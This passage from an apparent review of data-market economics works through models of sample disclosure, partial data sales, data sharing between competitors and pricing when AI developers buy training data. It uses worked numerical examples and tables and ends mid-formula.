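In *Data Evaluation*, Hong Zheng, Lin Tian and Guo Li study a seller who will later compete with the buyer. The two firms make similar products, and each must decide how much to produce before it knows how strong demand will be. The seller's data help forecast demand.

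In this model, data quality depends on how much demand varies in the market that the data describe. Records from a market with volatile demand (variance σ_H) are worth more than equally accurate records from a market with steady demand (variance σ_L), because a forecast is of little use when demand hardly changes. Only the seller knows which kind of market it is. A buyer who gets a share x of the records can forecast demand with an error variance of 1/x, so using half the records instead of the full set doubles the error variance.

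The buyer would pay at most T(σ, x) for a share x. This amount rises with x, but more and more slowly. It is higher in a volatile market and falls as the two products become closer substitutes.

If the buyer knew that the market was volatile, the seller would sell all the data and give no free sample, because a sample would only lower the price through hold-up. The sale would make the buyer a better-informed competitor, but the price would more than make up for that unless their products were very similar. When the buyer doesn't know whether the market is volatile, the owner of bad data gains by claiming that its market is volatile too, so a seller of good data needs a way to show that its data is good.

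### Two ways to stand out

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a share x of a good dataset is worth 10√x to the buyer, so the whole is worth 10, and the whole of a bad dataset is worth 6. A seller who admits that its dataset is bad sells all of it for 6. To prove its quality, the seller of a good dataset must therefore do something that would earn the seller of a bad dataset no more than 6 if it did the same.

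One method is a free sample. If the buyer takes a large enough sample as a sign of good data, it will pay 10 − 10√x for the rest. A bad seller who gave away an equally large sample would get the same price, so the good seller has to make the sample big enough to bring that price down to 6:

10 − 10√x = 6, so √x = 0.4 and x = 0.16

The good seller gives away 16% of the data and sells the other 84% for 6.

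A good seller can instead give nothing away and sell only part of its data. If the two firms didn't compete, it could sell at most 36%, because a bad seller who copied it would then receive 10√0.36 = 6, no more than it earns honestly. A seller that competes with the buyer also keeps an advantage in the product market when it holds data back. Suppose holding back three-quarters of the data is worth 1 to a bad seller and 2 to a good one, whose market is harder to predict. A bad seller who passed off a quarter of its data as good would receive 10√0.25 = 5 and keep an advantage worth 1, for a total of 6. It would gain nothing by copying, so selling a quarter is enough to prove quality.

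| Seller | Given away | Sold | Price | Advantage kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, sells everything | 0% | 100% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Good, gives a sample | 16% | 84% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Good, sells only part | 0% | 25% | 5 | 2 | 7 |

In the paper's terms, the sample x₁ is the solution to

T(σ_H, 1) − T(σ_H, x₁) = T(σ_L, 1)

and the partial sale x is the solution to

Π(σ_L, x) + T(σ_H, x) = Π(σ_L, 1) + T(σ_L, 1)

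where Π(σ, x) is what the seller earns in the product market when the buyer has a share x of the data.

Zheng, Tian and Li prove that the pattern in the table holds generally in their model. With a sample, the good seller sells more data at a higher price but makes less profit. The sample brings the price down to exactly what a bad seller gets for all its data. The price of a partial sale has to be lower than that, because a bad seller who copied it would also keep some of its advantage over the buyer.

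The paper's own formulas require a much larger sample than the square roots do. In a numerical check, the researchers use demand variances of 1 and 0.5 and fairly close substitutes (0.6 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). With these values, the good seller has to give away about 48% of its data before selling the other 52%. Without a sample, it sells only 19% of its data, at a price about 15% lower, yet this smaller sale adds nearly five times as much to its profit.

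### Why the sample earns the good seller nothing

In the table, the good seller who gives a sample ends up with 6, the same as if it had given no sample and let the buyer believe its data were bad. This is true in the full model for any parameter values. A sample of a given size lowers the final price by the same amount for both sellers, because a buyer who has been persuaded values either seller's data as good. A sample therefore deters a bad seller only when it is large enough to use up the whole premium for good data. A partial sale deters a bad seller before the premium is used up, because a bad seller loses more by holding data back than a good one does.

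Zheng, Tian and Li find that a seller with good data who wants to prove its quality offers no sample when it can choose the size of the sample and the size of the sale together. In their main model, sellers offer samples only because they must prove quality through the sample before deciding how much of the rest to sell. When they do, the buyer ends up with all the data, so production matches demand better and consumers gain. A marketplace that charges commission also earns more, which may explain why marketplaces encourage samples that sellers would rather not give.

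This result depends on the buyer judging a sample by its size alone. Zheng, Tian and Li also consider samples whose contents are informative, but they argue that the contents are redundant once the buyer can tell from the size which seller it is facing. This argument seems hasty, because a bad seller thinking of copying a good one has to worry about what the buyer will find in the sample.

Suppose, in the illustration, that a share x of a bad dataset is worth 6√x and that the buyer recognises a bad sample half the time. A bad seller who copies the good one then earns 10 − 10√x half the time and 6 − 6√x the other half, an average of 8 − 8√x. A sample of about 6% is enough to lower this average to 6. The good seller earns 7.5, more than it could get by selling a quarter of its data. Samples become the better method once buyers have a fair chance of spotting bad data.

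If the buyer can evaluate a sample but not use it for anything else, the seller loses nothing by providing it. The buyer therefore can't infer the data's quality from the sample's size and has to judge it from the contents. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study samples of this kind when several sellers compete.

### When both sellers prefer an uncertain buyer

A good seller may not want to prove that its data is good. In the illustration, if half of all sellers have bad data and the buyer can't tell which, the buyer will pay 8 for a whole dataset. The bad seller then gets 8 instead of 6, and the good seller gets 8 instead of the 7 it could earn from a partial sale. The good seller would rather prove its quality only if more than three-quarters of sellers had bad data, because the average price would then fall below 7. The paper's formulas, with the parameter values given earlier, also put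 this threshold at about 75%.

Such an arrangement may not last, because a good seller could gain by making a different offer. Suppose the advantage from holding data back is proportional to the amount held back. A good seller could offer half its data for 7, slightly less than that half is worth. Holding back the other half would give it an advantage worth 1.33, for a total of 8.33, more than the 8 it was getting. A bad seller who made the same offer would have only 7.67. A buyer who works this out should conclude that only a good seller would make the offer, and accept it.

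Game theorists call this test the intuitive criterion. Zheng, Tian and Li prove that the outcome in which the buyer stays uncertain always fails it, and that both ways of proving quality pass. Their finding that buyers sometimes stay uncertain relies on a different rule, which selects the outcome that the seller of good data prefers. How long buyers stay uncertain in practice therefore depends on how much they infer from an unusual offer.

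Sellers who don't compete with their buyers have even less reason to prove quality by giving away a sample or selling only part of their data. In the illustration, such a seller earns 6 whether it gives away 16% of its data or sells only 36%. The average price is higher than 6 as long as any sellers have good data. Zheng, Tian and Li find something similar when the buyer's and seller's products complement each other. In that case, a sample can prove quality, though selling only part of the data can't, and a seller with good data always earns more by leaving the buyer uncertain.

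Many sellers of AI training data, such as labelling companies and brokers, don't compete with the laboratories they supply. The main model fits these sellers less well than it fits a news publisher whose archive goes into a chatbot that answers questions about the news.

### Giving data to a larger rival

The good seller in *Data Evaluation* protects itself by keeping data from a competitor. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* (Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm that profits from giving its data to a competitor for free. The gift differs from a free sample because no sale follows it and nobody doubts the data's quality, so the firm has a reason to reveal data other than proving its quality.

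In their model, a large firm has a monopoly in one market, say internet search, and enters another, say smartwatches, where a specialist already sells them. Data from watches improve the search engine, and data from searches improve the large firm's watch. The specialist decides whether to share the data its watches collect. Both firms then choose how much to spend on improving their products, and finally how much to produce.

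Bhargava and colleagues show that sharing would always reduce the specialist's profit if neither firm changed its spending on quality. Sharing improves the large firm's search engine, which attracts more users and generates more data, and those data make the large firm's watch a stronger competitor.

But once the large firm receives the specialist's data, it invests less in its own watch and sells fewer units, because each sale it takes from the specialist also deprives it of some of the data that improve its search engine. The specialist responds by investing more and selling more.

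The size of the effect depends on how much the data from one market add to the price customers will pay in the other. Suppose each unit sold in one market adds 0.2 to that price in the other, and basic demand is equally strong in both. The paper's equations imply that sharing would cost the specialist about 1% of its profit if investment stayed fixed. When both firms adjust their investment, the specialist's profit rises by about 12%. Its sales rise by 5.8%, and the large firm's sales in the specialist's market fall by 2.6%.

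Both firms gain, but the specialist's customers lose. Total sales in that market fall by about 0.5% in this example because the two firms compete less. The large firm's customers in its original market usually benefit from the extra data. But if the rate is above about 0.31, the large firm relies so much on the gift that it produces less there too, and those customers also lose. Bhargava and colleagues therefore warn governments against assuming that data sharing between companies is good for competition.

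The mechanism requires three conditions. The specialist must commit to sharing data before the large firm invests, so that the sharing can influence those investments. The large firm must have another business that the data improve. The data must also keep coming from the specialist's sales. If a publisher handed over a finished archive, a rival would have no reason to care how the publisher did afterwards, so the argument applies better to a stream of user data than to most datasets sold for AI training.

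The result still holds when firms compete on price instead of quantity, when data improve the product that generated them, and when data are more useful in one market than in the other. The researchers limit the rate to about 0.35 because above that their equations no longer have the kind of solution they study. They acknowledge that sharing could backfire if the large firm is aggressive enough to drive the specialist out of business.

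The specialist gains from sharing its data without payment only if the two firms compete. If the large firm stayed out of the watch market, the specialist would neither gain nor lose by sharing, so it would share for any payment. If the large firm enters, the specialist would even pay it to take the data if necessary. The large firm also gains, so a specialist with enough bargaining power could presumably charge for the data.

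Bhargava and colleagues cite the Chinese company Mobvoi as a real example. Its TicWatch Pro 5 competes with Google's own smartwatch, yet users must agree to let Google have data that the watch collects. But the TicWatch runs on Google's operating system, so Mobvoi may have had little choice, which weakens the example.

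## Models of many sellers competing for one buyer

Competition gives a seller an added reason to show samples of its data, because the buyer will choose whichever dataset looks best. But a free sample may make the seller's data look worse than a rival's, and even the seller the buyer chooses may sell less once the buyer knows how good its data are. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues work out how the balance of these effects changes as the number of sellers grows.

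Their buyer wants to estimate one number, such as the average delivery time in a city. Each seller can supply independent measurements that scatter around the true value in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The measurements have standard deviation σ_L if the seller's data are good and a larger one, σ_H, if they are bad. Every seller has the same chance μ of having good data, whatever the others have. Events then unfold in this order:

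1. Each seller commits to a number of free records, from zero up to some maximum. It can't choose one, because a single record has no scatter to measure.
2. A buyer arrives with a particular question. Each seller learns how good its data are for that question and what each record costs to supply.
3. The sellers hand over their free records and report their costs, which they may misstate.
4. The buyer decides whom to buy from, how many records to buy and what to pay.

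The sellers commit to what they will show before they know the quality of their data, so the buyer cannot infer low quality when a seller shows nothing, and unravelling never starts. In this model, giving away sample records costs the seller nothing, and the buyer can use them only for evaluation.

### How the buyer judges a sample

The buyer doesn't know the true value, so the average of the free records is no help in judging quality. It looks only at their sample variance S², which measures how widely they scatter. For m free records, the evidence in favour of good data is the likelihood ratio

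Λ = (σ_H/σ_L)^(m−1) × exp[−(m−1)S²(σ_H² − σ_L²)/(2σ_H²σ_L²)]

and Bayes' rule gives a probability of μΛ/(μΛ + 1 − μ) that the data are good.

Suppose the standard deviation is 25 for good data and 50 for bad, and 60% of sellers have good data. If five free records have a sample variance of 625, the true variance of good data, the buyer becomes 84% sure that the data are good. If the sample variance is 2,500, the true variance of bad data, that probability drops to about 6%, so the buyer gets stronger evidence from five records when the data look bad than when they look good.

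### Virtual cost

Each seller's cost per record is private, so a seller with cheap records can pretend that they are expensive. The buyer knows only how costs are distributed. Let F(c) be the chance that a seller's cost is at most c, and f(c) the density of costs at c. The seller's *virtual cost* is

ψ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c)

If a buyer offers every seller the same price c and then raises it by a tiny amount dc, it attracts an extra share f(c)dc of sellers and pays each of them about c. It also pays dc more to the share F(c) who would have accepted the old offer. The extra spending per extra seller is therefore c + F(c)/f(c). The second term is the information rent that the buyer must leave to sellers with lower costs.

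The same term appears in an auction. To make honesty worthwhile, the buyer must pay a seller with cost c an expected amount of

c × n(c) + ∫ n(t)dt, with t running from c to the highest possible cost,

where n(c) is the number of records it expects to buy at a reported cost of c. The integral is the profit the seller could have made by exaggerating. Averaged over all possible costs, this payment equals the average of n(c)ψ(c), a result from Roger Myerson's 1981 theory of auctions. The buyer can therefore plan as if every record cost it ψ(c).

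In the simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, costs per record are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, so the virtual cost is ψ(c) = 2c − 0.5. A seller whose records cost 1 each has a virtual cost of 1.5.

### The buyer's rule

The buyer wants an accurate estimate but also dislikes paying. Let λ be the weight it puts on money, and let σ̄² be the variance it expects from a seller's data after seeing the free records. It chooses quantities n₁, n₂ and so on to minimise

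1/(n₁/σ̄₁² + n₂/σ̄₂² + …) + λ(n₁ψ₁ + n₂ψ₂ + …)

The first term is the variance of the best weighted average of everything the buyer purchases. A unit of money spent with one seller buys 1/ψ records, which add 1/(σ̄²ψ) to the sum inside the brackets. This rate doesn't depend on how much the buyer spends, so the buyer should purchase everything from the seller with the lowest σ̄²ψ, which is expected variance times virtual cost.

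It then has to choose n to minimise σ̄²/n + λψn. Setting the derivative to zero gives −σ̄²/n² + λψ = 0, so

n = σ̄/√(λψ)

rounded down to a whole number. A seller that reports a higher cost is less likely to win and sells no more if it does. The payments can therefore make honesty its best policy.

With λ = 0.007 and a virtual cost of 1.5, the example gives:

| What the buyer knows about the winner | Expected variance | Records bought |
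|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 60% chance | 1,375 | 361 |
| Its data are good | 625 | 243 |
| Its data are bad | 2,500 | 487 |

A seller that has proved its data good beats a silent rival as long as its virtual cost is no more than 2.2 times the rival's. But it then sells 243 records instead of 361, because the buyer needs fewer good records to reach the accuracy it wants. A seller known to have bad data would sell more records, but it wins only if its virtual cost is less than 55% of a silent rival's.

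A lone seller should therefore show nothing in this model. It sells 361 records that way, while complete proof would give it average sales of about 341, from a 60% chance of selling 243 and a 40% chance of selling 487.

### When proof pays

The next table applies these formulas to the case where one seller lets the buyer learn its true quality and all its rivals stay silent. Profits are averages over all possible costs and both quality levels, without rounding the quantities. The narrow gap is the one in the example, with standard deviations of 25 and 50, and the wide gap has standard deviations of 0.5 and 50.

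| Number of sellers | Narrow gap, silent | Narrow gap, proves quality | Wide gap, silent | Wide gap, proves quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | 207 | 187 | 120 |
| 2 | 82 | 82 | 70 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 43 | 17 | 2 |

When the gap is narrow, providing proof slightly lowers a lone seller's profit, makes almost no difference when there are two sellers, and more than doubles a seller's profit when there are five. When the gap is wide, sellers do worse by providing proof in all three cases, because a buyer that knows the data are excellent needs only about four records.

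Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a general result for each situation. Under their no-disclosure theorem, for any number of sellers, there are quality levels and a value of μ at which an equilibrium exists where no seller gives free records. The proof first finds a minimum profit for a seller that gives none, which shrinks roughly with the square of the number of sellers but grows with the buyer's uncertainty. It then considers what happens if one seller does give free records. If σ_H is a large enough multiple of σ_L, even two records almost always reveal which kind of data that seller has. It then never wins if its data are bad, and if they are good, its sales become tiny compared with those of a winner that gave no records.

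The proof relies on the assumption that good data are common to guarantee that bad data never win. When costs range from 0.5 to 2, μ must exceed 14/15. Suppose μ is 0.95 and the gap is wide. The product of expected variance and virtual cost is then at least 2,500 × 0.5 = 1,250 for a seller with bad data and at most about 125 × 3.5 = 438 for a silent rival. With two sellers, a seller who stays silent earns about 25 on average, while one who provides complete proof earns less than 3.

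The full-disclosure theorem fixes the quality levels and adds sellers instead. Beyond some number of sellers, it is an equilibrium for all of them to give the maximum number of free records, and there is no other equilibrium if the buyer uses the rule above. The proof relies on a limit to how good a small sample can look. Even if the free records hardly scatter at all, the buyer can't rule out that bad data produced them by luck. In the example with standard deviations of 25 and 50, the limits are:

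| Free records | Highest possible chance that the data are good | Lowest possible expected variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1,375 |
| 2 | 75% | 1,094 |
| 3 | 86% | 893 |
| 4 | 92% | 769 |
| 5 | 96% | 700 |

Suppose sellers can give at most five records and one gives only four. If any rival gets an expected variance close to 700 and has a cost close to the minimum, the seller that gave four can't win, even with the luckiest sample and the lowest cost. Every extra rival is another chance for this to happen, so the chance of winning with four records falls exponentially as the number of sellers grows. The profit of a seller that gives five falls only with the square of that number, so giving five is more profitable once there are enough sellers. A similar comparison rules out any other equilibrium. If some sellers give less than the maximum, the one among them with the worst chance of winning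 can gain by switching to the maximum.

The two theorems don't conflict. If the number of sellers is fixed, a wide enough gap in quality can keep all of them from disclosing, but if the gap is fixed, all of them disclose once there are enough sellers.

The full-disclosure theorem doesn't specify how many sellers are enough, and its proof is very conservative. In the example, a given rival has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting both the lucky sample and the low cost that the proof requires. The proof's argument alone would require tens of thousands of sellers.

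### What the simulations found

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also simulated markets with 2 to 10 sellers, each offering at most five free records. They kept σ_H at 50 and varied σ_L so that their ratio ran from 2 to 300, with μ = 0.6 and λ = 0.007. For each strategy, they used 100,000 random draws to estimate what one seller would earn by departing from what all the others did.

| Market | Free records per seller in equilibrium |
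|---|---|
| Low ratio, or many sellers | 5 |
| Ten sellers, every ratio tested | 5 |
| High ratio and few sellers | 0 |
| Between these regions, for any number of sellers from 2 to 9 | 2 |
| Five sellers at ratios of 140 to 250, or six at 300 | Either 0 or 2 |

Ten sellers were therefore enough for full disclosure, far fewer than the proof would require. The no-disclosure equilibria are also more robust than their proof suggests, because they appeared at μ = 0.6, whereas the proof requires μ above 14/15.

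The buyer's formula may explain why sellers sometimes give away two records. Suppose the ratio is 100, the virtual cost is 1.5, and the free records look as good as possible. A winning seller that gave two records sells 40, while one that gave three sells 6 and one that gave five sells 4. Two records are enough to beat a rival that gives none, and they still leave the buyer with some doubt, which makes the buyer order more.

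In the markets with two equilibria, the outcome depends on what sellers expect of each other. If all five sellers withhold samples, none gains by giving one, and if all five give two records, none gains by stopping.

The full-disclosure theorem does not cover every simulated market. It assumes that σ_L is at least 3√(λψ), where ψ is the highest possible virtual cost, so that the buyer always wants at least three records. In the simulations ψ is 3.5, so σ_L must be at least 0.47. Since σ_H is 50, the theorem applies only when the ratio σ_H/σ_L is at most about 106. All the reported cases of multiple equilibria have higher ratios, so they do not show how the market behaves where the theorem applies. The full disclosure among ten sellers at ratios between 106 and 300 is also a result of the simulations alone. The no-disclosure theorem assumes that the buyer wants only one record, which is true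 at every simulated ratio.

A strategy counts as an equilibrium in the simulations only if it beats every alternative by at least two combined standard errors, and the simulations cover only cases in which all sellers use the same strategy. In some markets no strategy met this test, perhaps only because the strategies' results were too close to tell apart.

### A payment rule that rewards proof

The penalty for proving quality comes partly from how the buyer pays. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) proposes a different procurement auction, an auction in which sellers compete to supply one buyer. When the buyer knows each seller's quality, it scores each seller by multiplying their price per record by the variance of their data, and buys from the seller with the lowest score. It pays the winner per unit of information rather than per record, at the runner-up's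 price. The quantity follows the same square-root logic as before, but the total payment depends only on the runner-up's score.

Suppose a silent rival has an expected variance of 1,375 and a cost of 1, so its score is 1,375. A seller with a cost of 0.8 faces these outcomes, again with λ = 0.007:

| What the buyer knows about the seller | Records sold | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 443 | 443 | 89 |
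| Its data are good | 201 | 443 | 282 |
| Its data are bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A good seller still sells fewer records but gets the same money for them. With a 60% chance of good data, a seller makes an average profit of 169 by offering complete proof, nearly twice what it makes by staying silent.

This advantage doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If s is the runner-up's score, the seller's profit is (s − cσ̄²)/√(λs) when that is positive and zero otherwise. Better information spreads the possible values of σ̄² more widely around the same average. The seller gets the full gain when σ̄² turns out low, but its profit can't fall below zero when σ̄² turns out high. If the sellers in the free-sample model faced this payment rule, none would lose on average by committing to a larger evaluation-only sample, however wide the quality gap.

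The virtual-cost rule is close to the best the buyer can do with the information it has when the auction starts. But sellers anticipate that rule when they decide what to show. A buyer that could promise a more generous rule in advance might get more information, and possibly a better deal overall.

When only the sellers know how good their data are, Hu and colleagues have each seller state a price and a quality, and the buyer tests the winner's claim on the delivered data rather than on a free sample. The buyer pays nothing if the data are clearly noisier than claimed. The test has to be lenient, because simply comparing the claimed variance with the measured one would reject an honest seller about half the time. Under this test, bidding almost honestly is close to a seller's best choice. The seller claims slightly worse quality than it has, in case it fails the test by chance, and raises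 its price a little to cover the remaining risk. Both adjustments shrink as the buyer purchases more data.

The sellers in the free-sample model also know their data's quality by the time they bid, though the buyer never asks them about it. A buyer that could enforce a test after delivery might therefore not need free samples. But in the main version of this auction, the buyer keeps the data even when it refuses to pay. This gives it a reason to fail good data, so sellers would probably insist on a neutral tester.

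### How much depends on the assumptions

If sellers could hand-pick their free records, the free-sample model's test of quality would be useless. Among 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 50, five neighbouring values near the middle typically span only about 5 units. A seller of bad data could offer those five, and the buyer would be 96% sure that the data were good. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) describes a milder case, from work by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which each product has two attributes and its seller must reveal one. Sellers who can't commit to choosing at random reveal the better one, and this is best for consumers. A consumer who sees the better attribute still learns something true about the product, whereas the five hand-picked measurements are evidence only of the seller's selection.

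The ban on reusing free records matters more as the number of sellers grows. If the buyer could use free records in its estimate and all records were equally noisy, each free record would replace one that the buyer would have bought. Ten sellers giving five records each would cut a purchase of 361 records to 311. If 73 sellers did so, the buyer would have 365 free records and buy nothing. Full disclosure by many sellers is therefore profitable only if evaluation-only access actually prevents reuse.

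Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume Gaussian data mainly because it keeps the formula for Λ simple, and they expect similar results for other distributions. A more serious limit is that their model centres all data on the true value, leaving biased data for future work. A faulty sensor that adds ten minutes to every delivery time may produce very consistent readings, and the buyer would take their low variance as a sign of quality. It is also unclear how to define variance for a collection of novels or computer programs. Hu and colleagues use a broader measure, the amount of information each record provides about whatever the buyer wants to estimate. They apply it to image labels, where a supplier might reuse labels or hire people who tend to make the same mistakes.

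The assumption that each seller's data quality is independent may be the least realistic, since brokers often resell data from the same sources. If ten brokers offer the same archive to a buyer who knows this, a sample from one reveals the quality of all ten and gives that broker no advantage. Its only effect is to cut average sales from 361 to 341, as it would for a lone seller. All ten should therefore stay silent, and adding more brokers would not change that. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) notes that most earlier research on disclosure by several parties assumed that all informed parties had the same information. It studies the intermediate case, in which their evidence is related but not identical.

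### Competition and disclosure in general

Economists have asked more broadly whether competition makes firms reveal more. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that it can do the opposite. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can reveal whether its own drug suits each patient, and these are the shares of all patients who buy from it:

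| | Rival stays silent | Rival reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays silent | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so both stay silent and sell to 25%. If they colluded, they would both reveal and sell to 34%.

Gentzkow and Kamenica find the exact condition under which competition can never leave people with less information than collusion would. Whatever the others do, each firm must be able to produce alone any more informative outcome that the firms could produce together. They call such a setting Blackwell-connected. Data sellers fail this condition because each can give samples only of its own data, and because the number of samples is capped. The effect of competition then depends on the details of the market, which fits the mix of withholding and disclosure in the simulations. In the drug example, each company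 would reveal the truth about the other's drugs if it could.

Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, reach a result closer to the full-disclosure theorem. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, and all of them reveal everything in the limit. The senders compete only to be chosen, so no drop like the one from 361 records to 243 discourages them from disclosing. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds full disclosure with any number of senders, under some technical conditions, when one sender's gain is always another's loss. Data sellers are not in a zero-sum game, because what the buyer learns also changes how much it buys in total.

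The closest parallel to the auction stage is Terstiege and Wasser's model in *Competitive Information Disclosure to an Auctioneer*. Bidders decide how much to reveal about what an object is worth to them, and the auctioneer then designs the auction to maximize revenue. A bidder that reveals more gives up some information rent but improves its chance of winning. A lone bidder would reveal only enough to secure a lower price, and the auctioneer would gain nothing. But competition can change this. For example, if each of two bidders values the object at 4 with a probability of one in four and otherwise at 1, both reveal everything and the auctioneer's revenue rises by 32%.

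Competing bidders can reveal so much that they all end up worse off. If each of two bidders is equally likely to value the object at 1, 2 or 3.5, disclosure cuts a bidder's average profit from 0.25 to 0.11, assuming the auctioneer breaks ties at random. Neither bidder can avoid this loss by staying silent while the other discloses.

Competition doesn't necessarily produce the information that would help the buyer most. Banerjee and colleagues study two firms that each choose a pass-or-fail test for their product before they know how good it is. The buyer sees how hard each test was and which products passed, then tries to pick the better product. When the firms choose their own tests, the buyer picks the worse product 23% of the time. If the buyer gave one firm a test that a third of products pass and the other a test that two-thirds pass, the buyer would be wrong only 17% of the time. The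 firms choose tests that are too hard, but banning the hardest ones barely helps. Making both firms take the same test is worse than letting them choose, with the buyer wrong at least 25% of the time. A data marketplace that put every seller through one standard test could have the same problem.

*The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (2025) shows that such losses are bounded when the qualities of the competing products are independent. Leaving disclosure to competition then worsens the result by at most a constant factor, even if the competitors have different goals.

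## Models of a buyer who can test the data better than the seller

Most of the models so far, including the free-sample model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, assume the seller knows at least as much about quality as the buyer. The model by He and colleagues instead assumes that the buyer, an AI developer, knows more. They call this a reversed information asymmetry because the seller knew more in Akerlof's market for lemons.

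### How a developer can know more than the owner

A developer's main advantage is pilot training, the trial runs described earlier, which few data owners have the computers or staff to copy. The developer can also run a quality classifier, a program that scores documents by how useful they are likely to be for training.

Developers also know which errors their current models make, and a seller can't discover those errors by testing its own data. Huang and colleagues model this private knowledge.

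Earlier work also raised the concern that such buyers underpay. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023) notes that a buyer can pay less than the data are worth to it if only the buyer knows that value. *Smart Buyers* (Burkart and Lee, 2016) studies the same problem outside the data trade, using examples such as a film studio that can judge a novel's box-office potential better than the novelist can.

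Real tests fall short of the perfect, costless ones in He and colleagues' main model. Measuring exactly what each provider's data add requires repeated retraining, which *A Theory of Data Acquisition and Pricing at Scale* describes as infeasible in practice. The industry blog post *Minding the Data Quality Gap* describes human reviewers checking thousands of samples one at a time, once for the seller and again for the buyer, because neither trusts the other to catch every fault.

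### When the developer names the price

Suppose a good dataset is worth 10 to the developer and a bad one is worth 4. Half of all datasets are good, and either kind costs the seller 1 to prepare and deliver. The seller has a private signal of the dataset's quality, which is right 80% of the time.

If the developer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers 1 whatever the quality. The seller accepts because 1 covers its cost and refusing would leave it no better off. The developer has no reason to offer more for good data, so the seller learns nothing about quality from the offer. The developer gains 9 on a good dataset and 3 on a bad one, an average of 6, and the seller makes no profit.

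He and colleagues call this 6 an information rent, but the developer earns it because it makes the final offer, not because of what it knows. A developer that had tested nothing would also offer 1, because even bad data are worth more than that. A seller who knew its data were good could still do no better than accept, so a sample would change nothing for either side.

The result also depends on the seller having no other potential buyer. Suppose a rival developer would pay 8 for good data and 3 for bad, and only the developers can tell them apart. An offer of 3 is fair for bad data, but a developer who sees good data would be tempted to offer 3 too, so the seller has to turn down most offers of 3. Burkart and Lee point out that this reverses the pattern in a lemons market, because an uninformed seller is most reluctant to trade at low prices, whereas an uninformed buyer is most reluctant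 at high ones. Their remedy is to give the seller a share of the later gains, as publishers do when they pay royalties.

### When the seller names the price

He and colleagues next let the seller set its price before the developer responds. In the version most favourable to the seller, it asks for what it expects the data to be worth to the developer:

- after a good signal, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8
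- after a bad signal, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2

The developer refuses every bad dataset, because both prices are above 4. It buys the good ones, gaining 1.2 if the seller recognised the quality and 4.8 if the seller underrated it. The good but underrated datasets, which He and colleagues call "hidden gems", are only a tenth of the total but provide half of the developer's average gain of 0.96.

With even odds, that average is Δ × γ × (1 − γ), where Δ is the difference in value between good and bad data and γ is the accuracy of the seller's signal. Here it is 6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96. He and colleagues prove that, whatever the odds, the gain shrinks as the seller's signal improves and disappears when the seller knows for certain whether the data is good.

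The developer gains more when there are more sellers, because it has more of their pricing mistakes to choose from. It takes every underpriced dataset if it can license as many as it likes, or the best bargain if it wants only one. When it wants only one, its average gain rises from 0.96 with one seller to 2.64 with five and 4.36 with twenty. With twenty sellers, there is an 88% chance that at least one has underrated a good dataset.

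Better-informed sellers can then benefit the developer. With twenty sellers, it gains 4.36 if their signals are right 80% of the time, but only 3.59 if they are right 60% of the time. Sellers with poor signals underrate good data more often, but they put little trust in a bad signal and still ask 6.4 after receiving one. With twenty sellers to choose from, the developer needs only one who underrates good data, and it gains more the less that seller asks.

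### Would sellers ask those prices?

A seller who asks 5.2 after a bad signal makes a sale only if the signal was wrong, which happens one time in five. A seller who understood that the developer refuses bad data would not choose this price. The developer will pay up to 10 for good data and up to 4 for bad. Any price between 4 and 10 therefore sells only good data, and the seller might as well ask 10. (A real seller would ask slightly less, so that the developer has a reason to say yes.)

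| Seller's signal | Profit asking 10 | Profit asking its expected value | Profit asking 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7.20 | 6.24 | 3.00 |
| Bad | 1.80 | 0.84 | 3.00 |

The seller should ask 10 after a good signal and 4 after a bad one. This raises its average profit from 3.54 to 5.10 and changes what the developer gains in each case:

| Data | Signal | Share of datasets | Developer's gain at 8.8 or 5.2 | Developer's gain at 10 or 4 |
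|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 40% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Good | Bad | 10% | 4.8 | 6 |
| Bad | Good | 10% | No sale | No sale |
| Bad | Bad | 40% | No sale | 0 |

The main finding holds after this correction. The developer still profits from underrated datasets, which are now its only source of profit, though its average gain falls from 0.96 to 0.60. The share of datasets that go unsold also falls, from half at the original prices to a tenth at prices of 10 and 4. Each unsold dataset is a failed trade, because even the bad ones are worth more than they cost to supply.

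The developer does not always gain from a worse-informed seller. A seller whose signal is right 60% of the time asks 10 even after a bad signal, which leaves the developer with no gain, because a 40% chance of making 9 has a higher expected profit than making 3 for certain.

| Accuracy of the seller's signal | Developer's gain if the seller asks its expected value | Developer's gain if the seller foresees refusal |
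|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.44 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The original claim holds up better when good data are rare. If only one dataset in five is good, a seller with no useful signal asks a price of 4, and the developer gains 1.2 on average. Nothing the seller learns can raise that average gain.

He and colleagues also conclude that the developer's gain grows in proportion to the gap between good and bad data. That conclusion also fails in the example. If good data were worth 20, the seller would ask 20 even after a bad signal, and the developer would gain nothing.

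The conclusion does hold under their own formula for what data are worth, at least for developers of the strongest models. To solve a share z of all tasks, a developer needs

(1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1

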